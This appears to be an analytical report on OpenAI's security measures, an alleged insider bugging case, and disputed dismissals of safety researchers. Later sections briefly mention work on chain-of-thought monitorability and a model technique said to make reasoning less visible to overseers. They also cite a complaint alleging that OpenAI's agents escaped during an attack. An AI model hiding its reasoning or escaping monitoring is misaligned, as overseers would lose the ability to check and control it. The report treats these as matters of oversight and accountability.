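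In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had physically separated parts of its systems from outside networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). This arrangement is called an air gap. A remote hacker needs an insider or an infected device to reach an air-gapped machine, but its users have to move data in and out without an outside network, which is slow. An air gap also cannot protect the models that customers are using. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explained that people can only use a model if its weights are on machines they can reach over the internet.

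The same report described information tenting, OpenAI's name for compartmentalisation by project. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that only employees admitted to the o1 reasoning model project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared parts of the office. SiliconANGLE adds that tents separated code and data as well as conversations.

Restricting what employees may say in shared office spaces is useful because firewalls can't stop the loose talk that worried RAND's experts. Like the need-to-know rule, a tent limits what one employee can give away, but it doesn't stop people inside the tent from revealing what they know.

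Tenting also drew the clearest complaint. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Researchers outside a tent could not get results that might have saved them a month's work, and cooperation between teams slowed. The same person said that OpenAI later became better at "reading in" people on only the projects they needed. The term comes from intelligence work, where it means briefing someone on a secret programme.

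OpenAI's fingerprint readers are less of a burden on staff. They stop an intruder from using a lost or borrowed badge, and they give investigators a reliable record of who was in a room. By November 2026 the company also had "tented spaces" in its offices and turnstiles, which make it harder to slip in behind a colleague. It separated public meeting rooms from private ones and set different access rules for each, so that visitors would not wander past a whiteboard. These measures take researchers a few moments a day. They do little to stop an employee who has permission to be there, and in October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

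OpenAI was not especially strict compared with its rivals. Constantin writes that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

### The DeepSeek accusation

The 2025 reports gave OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a main reason for the tightening. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as far more expensive American ones. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the answers of OpenAI's models. OpenAI believed it had evidence, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". DeepSeek did not comment. McKay notes that the claim would be very hard to prove from the finished model, since DeepSeek had not released its training data.

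OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes one person close to OpenAI's security team as saying the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". This is a slightly odd explanation, since fingerprint readers and tents do nothing against distillation. Limits on how much a customer can ask and checks for suspicious accounts would have helped. OpenAI did add protections against distillation, and its *Security* page lists a September 2026 announcement about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. But most of the measures that newspapers reported in July 2025 were for a different kind of theft.

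The most likely connection is general. R1 showed OpenAI's executives that a Chinese competitor was close behind and, in their view, willing to copy. That would have given them good reason to worry about what else it might take.

Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, is more suspicious. He notes that OpenAI had just signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and suggests that the government's security standards might have prompted the changes. He also mentions Meta, which was then offering some AI researchers signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Both are plausible extra motives. Tents would help against Meta, because employees who leave for a competitor can take only what they know. But the tightening began in the summer of 2024, before R1, the contract and Meta's recruiting campaign, so none of these can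 have started it.

### Which controls came before which hires

Several of the strict controls were in place before the former officials arrived, which suggests that the officials did not introduce them. For most controls, the table gives the date they became public, so the real date may be earlier.

| Date | Hire | Control or policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Former FBI agents join corporate security | Promise to the White House on insider threats (July) |
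| January 2024 | | OpenAI is advertising for an insider-risk investigator |
| 5 June 2024 | | Internet access denied by default; several approvals for access to weights; expiring permissions |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins the board | |
| Summer 2024 | | General tightening begins; a tent surrounds o1 |
| October 2024 | Dane Stuckey | |
| From January 2025 | | Faster tightening after DeepSeek's R1 |
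| By July 2025 | | Fingerprint readers, isolated systems, stricter vetting of staff |
| August 2025 | Aristedes Mahairas | |
| By November 2026 | Recruits from the CIA | Turnstiles, tented office spaces, separate meeting rooms |

OpenAI described its main technical barriers eight days before it appointed Nakasone, and it must have built them well before that. It also set up the tent around o1 before Stuckey joined, since it released a version of the model in September 2024. The tent weakens the best argument for Nakasone's influence, because OpenAI was already dividing up information more strictly for its most important project when his committee recommended doing so that same month.

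Nearly all the measures in the table predate Mahairas. The fingerprint readers were working before he arrived, and in May 2025 OpenAI was already promising "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and systems. Only the turnstiles and the newer office arrangements might be his, and nobody has said publicly that they are. He may have made the existing rules work better, which is most of what a good head of security does but is rarely reported.

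The earlier FBI recruits are more likely to have influenced the measures in the table, because they arrived in 2023, before almost all of them. But their team protected people and buildings, while engineers built the controls of June 2024. OpenAI's technical staff seem to have built the barriers around the weights, and the former agents seem to have had more to do with the offices and the investigations.

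### Dismissals in the insider-risk team

In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays The Information's report of the dismissals, which OpenAI confirmed. The company said it faced a wider range of threats as it grew and had to adapt the team to them.

Zafar writes both that OpenAI fired these people and that it laid them off. Firing suggests that they had done something wrong, while a layoff suggests that OpenAI no longer wanted their jobs done in the same way. OpenAI's explanation fits a layoff better. A layoff would also be consistent with the Financial Times' report that the company was "aggressively" adding security staff that year, if it was replacing these people with others who had different skills. Zafar doesn't say how many people left or in which month, so it is unclear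 how much of the team they made up, or whether Mahairas had already arrived and was choosing his own people.

Whatever the reason, it was risky. An insider-risk investigator knows which behaviour sets off an alert, so a disgruntled one would be unusually well placed to help a thief.

### The shared code

The controls left at least one large gap. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter, says that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and untidiness once gave some protection, because a thief would have had trouble finding anything, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

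This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a company full of tents. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. Both accounts could well be true. If so, the tents covered a few prized projects, while any engineer with ordinary access could see a great deal of other useful material.

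Employees had complained to executives and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Walker (2026), in *OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT*, cites three of Reuters' sources who said that researchers' changes to the internal tools OpenAI used to test its models did not always go through a regular security review. OpenAI said that it now reviews them periodically. Walker notes that nobody has shown that the weaknesses caused a leak.

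In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, reassigned them and has since taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. Mahairas could have told him what a foreign intelligence service would look for in the shared code, but engineers had to split it up, and only someone with authority over them could take them off other projects to do it.

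## The listening device at OpenAI and the screening of foreign staff

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Nine days later, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has tried the case, and the law presumes him innocent. Even so, it is the best public test of whether OpenAI can catch an insider. It arose while the US government and AI companies were arguing over whether foreign staff should work with the most advanced models.

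### What prosecutors allege

The main official account is the US Department of Justice's press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The recorder, hidden in toilet paper, was in a USB port on the back of the television, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it was installed around 28 September, two days before staff found it. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there.

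Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and commercial deals. They also briefed government officials there, according to the FBI affidavit quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

On 5 October Alfozan allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television while a hidden camera filmed him. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions this footage as showing him plant the device, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. The footage is better evidence that he knew about the device than that he installed it.

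He also left a bag unattended in another room that day. It held his wallet, his identification and a second recorder much like the first. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which follows a release from the local US attorney, reports that OpenAI's security staff opened the bag. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that the FBI searched it. The accounts therefore differ on how much of the investigation OpenAI did itself, though this hardly affects the case against Alfozan.

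Prosecutors also rely on records of planning. They allege that before 28 September Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's addresses, its meeting rooms and their capacity, and executives' calendars. Someone (a jury would have to decide who) also used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, connect it to Wi-Fi, disguise it and encrypt its memory card.

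The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Alfozan did not enter a plea when he first appeared in court on 13 October.

### Whether he worked for anyone

Senior officials described the arrest as a counterintelligence success. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said that protecting American AI was one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred to "foreign threats". The charge, however, can apply to anyone who secretly records other people's conversations, whether for a government, a future employer or themselves.

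Prosecutors brought a more serious charge in an earlier Saudi case in Silicon Valley. Wu (2019), a complaint sworn by an FBI agent, accused three men, two of them former Twitter employees, of acting in the United States as agents of a foreign government. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with that or with stealing trade secrets.

Most of the evidence of a Saudi connection comes from a memo in which prosecutors asked the court to keep the employee in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), he frequently exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and told him in May 2026 that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. He replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also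 said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested.

Investigators found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, that included finding an apartment, getting his wife a job and getting his son a Saudi passport. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of parental leave. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country.

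This evidence makes it plausible that he meant to move to Saudi Arabia and work on AI there, but it does not establish that anyone there asked him to record his employer or received a recording. People often take jobs in their home countries, and a government may help a citizen arrested abroad even if he never spied for it. But a person about to join a rival project would have a motive to collect his employer's secrets even if nobody had told him to.

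The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, has changed his mind about whether Alfozan should await trial in jail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that on 19 October Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, partly because the Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" share of his bail. Bail gives the accused something to lose if he flees, so a rich government's money would do little to keep Alfozan in San Francisco.

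On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan would pay half and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), an AFP report. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.

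Prosecutors replied that their investigation was unfinished. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing a CNBC report, says they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that one recorded meeting involved representatives of a foreign government. He had allegedly sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content, and had also been in touch with the Saudi communications ministry. Focal News is a small local site, so details that only it reports need some caution.

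If prosecutors can prove their claims about the files, they will have strong evidence of deliberate, organised recording, but they will not have shown who the recordings were for. On 25 November they asked the court to send the defendant back to jail, and a hearing was due on 3 December. Jury selection is due to start on 20 January 2027.

### Which protections failed and which worked

The table takes the prosecutors' account as true for the sake of argument.

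| Protection | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at hiring | OpenAI hired Alfozan and gave him ordinary access | Failed, though it is unclear what a check could have found |
| Access to the room | An engineer with no authority to enter got in | Failed |
| Monitoring of staff | Questions about rooms and executives' calendars set off no known alarm | Probably failed |
| Physical search | Staff found the recorder about two days after its installation | Worked, perhaps late |
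| Cameras | Footage connected Alfozan with the room | Worked |
| Referral to the FBI | Agents arrested him three days before his flight | Worked |
| Barriers around weights and code | OpenAI saw no sign that he had taken either | Held, or he never tested them |

The failure to control access to the room is the hardest to excuse. OpenAI had fingerprint readers in its offices by July 2025 and strict rules about who could join sensitive projects, yet someone with no reason to be in an executive meeting room could apparently reach the back of its television. Nobody has explained how he got in, but he may have followed a colleague, or the room may have been unlocked.

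OpenAI's hiring is harder to judge. The Financial Times reported stricter vetting of OpenAI's staff in July 2025, the month Alfozan started. Prosecutors say he and the royal exchanged messages throughout 2025, so some may predate his job, but an employer cannot read an applicant's private WhatsApp messages. He was also a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that lists a member of the royal family as a fellow partner. Nobody has accused that partner of anything. A background check might have found the connection, depending on when it began, but it would have justified a few questions and hardly a refusal to hire him.

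The recorder was found after two days, but prosecutors say the recordings on Alfozan's computer came from throughout September. If so, he must have used another recorder, or placed this one earlier and removed it, and OpenAI did not detect him for several weeks.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but it did not mention conversations, which the recorder was meant to capture. RAND's experts had worried about this kind of loss, which an air gap around the servers cannot prevent if executives discuss secret research in a bugged room.

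### Who gets the credit

In a statement on 13 October, which Information Age reproduces, OpenAI said it had used its models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified the employee who planted it. The company didn't say what the models did. They might have identified the recorder's parts or searched weeks of camera footage and door records, which would be useful work. But investigators also had film of a man looking behind the television, and a bag containing a recorder and his wallet. Connecting that evidence wouldn't require a very advanced model, and OpenAI has an interest in advertising the models it sells.

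Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Justice Department's release mentions Aristedes Mahairas, the former FBI agent who runs corporate security, or any of his colleagues from government. His team protects the company's people and buildings, so it was very likely involved. Mahairas joined OpenAI a month after Alfozan was hired, so he cannot have had much to do with the hiring.

OpenAI's handling of the nine days after the discovery is the best argument for giving the former agents some credit. Someone seems to have kept quiet, put a camera where the culprit would look and waited for him to come back, when the company might have announced the find to its staff or dismissed its first suspect at once. Watching for a culprit in this way is ordinary police work that former FBI agents would know how to do. But the FBI might have directed it, since it is not public when OpenAI called the bureau.

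OpenAI called the FBI this time, unlike in 2023, when executives told staff about the theft from the internal forum but did not tell law enforcement. If the company had only fired Alfozan, he could have reached Saudi Arabia before any agent questioned him. A former FBI agent in charge of security would probably have insisted on the call, but most lawyers would have too.

 

### Export law and the June 2026 letter

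Alfozan's nationality made the case part of a wider dispute about foreign staff at AI companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the dispute in detail and argues for one side.

When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, American export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. The rule has applied to makers of weapons, aircraft and computer chips for decades.

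On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied similar logic to AI models. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also had to end its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models, and it could send a similar letter about another model or to another company.

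The letter alarmed the industry, although it did not accuse any employee of spying. One reason was that officials had already considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Companies objected, and an executive order that June did not include the ban.

In a national security memorandum about a week before the letter, President Trump had told the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department to work with willing AI companies on securing their best models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". The order in the letter, by contrast, locked out Anthropic's foreign staff regardless of what vetting might have found.

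### The case for judging conduct

The practical argument against a ban is that American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank's project that tracks AI researchers. By its count, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading conferences such as NeurIPS in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

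These figures overstate how many people a ban would affect. Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons, and some foreign-educated researchers are Americans. A ban would probably still affect many people. China is recruiting such researchers, so a ban could lead some of them to take their knowledge there, which is what it is intended to prevent.

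Just Security proposes matching the checks to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would face questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with foreign officials. The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face a process closer to that for a security clearance, including questions about debt and divided loyalties, with repeated checks afterwards. Companies would also record what employees asked internal models and what the models answered, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

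Alfozan's case gives this proposal some support, because the questions should reveal things like continuing contact with a foreign royal. The case also shows a gap, because a company that graded its staff by their permissions might have checked him only lightly. He worked on products and had no authority to enter the executives' room, but a recorder can give someone information that their permissions do not cover.

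### The case for stricter limits

Supporters of tighter rules can point out that a company sees little of an employee's conduct. The messages in Alfozan's case became public because the FBI investigated him after the recorder was found. A well-trained agent would also have an unremarkable past, and Anthropic has already encountered job applicants with false identities. A clean record also doesn't protect someone whose parents live under a government that can threaten them.

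They can also cite the case of Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announces an indictment accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China. A single theft of model weights may do lasting harm, because nobody can take the copies back.

These are good reasons to be careful with the most sensitive jobs, but they do not justify a general ban. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of RAND's examples of damaging insiders, were Americans. A foreign intelligence service that could no longer place or recruit its own nationals would try harder to recruit other people, and a company that screened by nationality might watch those people less closely. The argument also easily turns into one about prejudice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2023 memo about Chinese spying,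 has said that OpenAI's human-resources staff called his worry racist.

Some limits by nationality already exist. Companies can share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but they have to apply separately for each Chinese citizen and keep that person away from the controlled work while they wait. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security accepts that companies may therefore have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model. A strict rule seems reasonable there, since it covers a small amount of dangerous work and leaves the person free to do the rest of their job.

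### What the government could add

Companies that try to do the deeper checks alone face a legal obstacle. California law requires an employer that pays an outside firm for a background check to tell the person, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

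Government help under the memorandum could avoid part of the problem, because an agency could keep the secret evidence and give the company only a recommendation about access. The agency could also know things that no private investigator could find, such as whether an applicant's contact abroad works for an intelligence service. But the employee might lose a career over a mistake they could not see or correct, and the company could not easily check the agency's reasoning.

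Someone at the company would have to receive the recommendation and decide what to do with it. Former FBI and CIA officers are obvious candidates, since they know how seriously to take such warnings and may be able to get a clearance quickly. They would also give the government a say in which researchers can work on the company's best models.

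## Researchers dismissed by OpenAI over sensitive information

OpenAI has twice fired safety researchers in disputes over sensitive information, first in April 2024 and again in October 2026. It has not publicly accused any of them of spying for a government or a competitor. Most of them say they were discussing their work with experts outside the company, as AI researchers have long done. Such discussions can end a career at an intelligence agency, but no public evidence suggests that the people OpenAI has hired from intelligence agencies were responsible for the dismissals. The first dismissals also happened before the best-known of these recruits arrived.

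### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote his memo because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. He first showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at OpenAI, he also sent it to a couple of board members.

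By his account, the directors then "hassled leadership about security", and managers made clear that they were very unhappy with him. The human-resources department gave him an official warning. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary on the affair, adds that the department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later. The immediate reason was that he had shared a document about preparedness, safety and security measures with some outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive first, and that sharing a document in this way was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the date was already public, since OpenAI had published its aim of solving alignment within four years. A competitor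 would have learned very little more from the line than from that published aim, although a company can set a deadline for safety research without expecting AGI by then.

Aschenbrenner says that before he was dismissed, a lawyer asked him about his views on AI progress, whether the government should be involved in AGI, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Sam Altman. He says he was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. If his account is accurate, the questions had little bearing on whether a document contained secrets, and they make it plausible that managers had lost confidence in him for other reasons.

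OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. In a July 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by The Star, a spokeswoman said that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. But Aschenbrenner says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he would only have received a warning if not for the memo. Nobody has published a document that would settle the matter. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had told its board about the early 2023 intrusion before he joined. If so, he was probably reacting to a later incident.

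The Information, which first reported the dismissals, wrote that OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher on reasoning who had spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman, so office politics may also have been a factor.

His memo never left the company. Directors are responsible for a company's security, so even a strict need-to-know rule would let them read a memo saying it was weak. If the department did warn him for sending it to them, secrecy does not explain the warning. OpenAI had at least an arguable case over the other document, which did leave the company.

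### The search for a leaker in 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on the safety of OpenAI's newest models, and the two men had also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked two outside organisations to examine what its agents had done. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the other was Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. METR published its findings on 26 August, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. (Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has been pressing OpenAI about the attack.)

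People were already arguing about how much the outsiders had been able to see. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited an independent audit of the incident".

The three researchers also shared an interest in what they call monitorability. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The chain of thought is useful for safety only as long as models keep doing their important thinking in it. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

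On 1 September The Information reported on a technique behind Astra that was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a report in the Wall Street Journal, says that the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

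The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected them of giving him details of its model designs. It fired all three on 1 October.

OpenAI dismissed the researchers before the Saudi engineer was arrested, although Free Press Journal presents the dismissals as following the arrest. Staff had found the recorder only the day before the dismissals, when the security team's inquiry was already under way, so the discovery cannot have prompted the inquiry. It may, however, have made executives less forgiving when they made their decision.

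The published accounts don't include the investigators' names or any claim that Aristedes Mahairas, or anyone else from the FBI or an intelligence agency, ran the inquiry or took part in it. An investigator wouldn't need counterintelligence training to think of looking for a leaker by asking the people who knew a secret whom they had been talking to. OpenAI's head of safety is the only senior person whom any of the three has described as dismissing them.

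### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has said little about the dismissals, and its wording has changed slightly. It first said that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, after the researchers had responded publicly, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI also described a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

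The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations. It did not describe the violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Employers have some good reasons not to explain a firing, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, and a full explanation here might also have disclosed the information OpenAI was trying to protect. As a result, outsiders have three fairly detailed denials but almost no detail about the accusation.

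### Three different accounts

The researchers' stories have less in common than the joint announcement suggested. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

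By his account, the complaint was about how he talked to METR, so his job description does not fully answer it. A contact who is supposed to send logs through a company system can still break a rule by discussing them on a private phone. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October. They write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. They also write that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood", which leaves open the possibility that he broke one without meaning to.

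Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says OpenAI fired him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he was coordinating with directors and top executives, believed that senior people supported the work, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. His account should be the easiest of the three to check, because the directors and executives know whether he kept them informed. The letter does not name them, and none has publicly confirmed or denied his account.

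Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. As far as she knows, her case had nothing to do with outside experts. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. Her own mail and the executive's appeared in one inbox, with nothing to show whose was whose. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

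This would explain why OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing" information as well as handling it. If Wang is right, much of the fault was OpenAI's. Expiring permissions, which the company already used in its research systems, would have ended her access automatically. OpenAI generally disputes the three researchers' account, but it has not publicly addressed what Wang says about the inbox.

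All three deny being the source of the article about Astra and say they do not know who was. They also say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that they weren't the source. Korbak knew a good deal about the subject of the leak, and according to the Wall Street Journal the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep models open to scrutiny, so an investigator could reasonably have wanted to question them first. OpenAI has not publicly said that it found them responsible for the article.

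The letter does not mention Greenblatt or Signal, which newspapers linked to the dismissals later in October. The researchers have since said they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI had asked two organisations, including Greenblatt's employer, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so a conversation with him could have been part of that audit, a breach of the rules about Astra, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing what the messages said, and some of the messages no longer exist.

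### Whether colleagues are afraid to speak

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They worry most about the people who stayed. They write that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that were ordinary a week earlier. Wang was blunter on social media, telling staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

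The evidence for this is hard to assess. The three had worked closely with the people they describe and had presumably heard from some of them. They also had an interest in making the dismissals look harmful, and they name no one who has kept quiet about a danger. But employees who are afraid to speak up seldom say so in interviews. OpenAI's staff had spoken out before. The letter says that 394 of them had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, whose title borrows a term Wang coined.

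The argument is quite strong even without testimony. OpenAI fired three people for breaking rules on information and did not say publicly what they had done. A cautious colleague who does not know where the limit is will probably avoid some conversations that OpenAI would have been happy for them to have. The company could reduce this effect by publishing the rule, without discussing anybody's case. The letter asks for a clear statement of this kind on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

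### What has happened since

The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or sharply reduce auditors' access. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of "embedded" evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

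OpenAI did not drop METR, so the worst fears have not come true. The access is narrower than Altman promised, but that might have happened anyway, because an executive can make a generous promise in a day and lawyers can then take two months to work out how much of it the company will sign.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Altman had until 13 November to answer. Democrats were in the minority in the House at the time, so the signatories could draw attention to the matter but had little power to compel an answer.

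Their letter contains one of the better arguments for outside review. It says that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An evaluator from METR would have had no release schedule to meet. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet tested that claim.

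### What changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner two months before Paul Nakasone joined the board and well over a year before Mahairas joined the security team, so neither man could have been involved. A few former FBI agents already worked in corporate security, but the only questioner Aschenbrenner describes is a lawyer. OpenAI therefore did not need its best-known security veterans to fire a researcher for sharing a document, and a manager with no government experience could have made the same decision in 2026.

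The 2026 inquiry was more intrusive than the one in 2024. By Aschenbrenner's account, a lawyer asked him in 2024 about his opinions and loyalties. In 2026, a security team asked to read private messages on personal phones. Several things could explain the change, and nobody has shown which did. People from the FBI and the CIA had joined OpenAI, but the company had been looking for insider-risk investigators since before it fired Aschenbrenner. By 2026 it also had more valuable secrets, and what looked like one of them had just appeared in the press.

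Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that sharing such a document was normal at the time, and Korbak and colleagues gave a similar defence in 2026, saying they had followed the company's norms as they then stood. If both accounts are right, OpenAI went more than two years without making clear to its safety researchers what they could tell outsiders, whereas if OpenAI is right, experienced people broke clear rules. The Hugging Face investigation makes the first explanation somewhat more likely for Korbak, since OpenAI had never run an outside inquiry of that kind.

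### Why the same act can be normal and a breach

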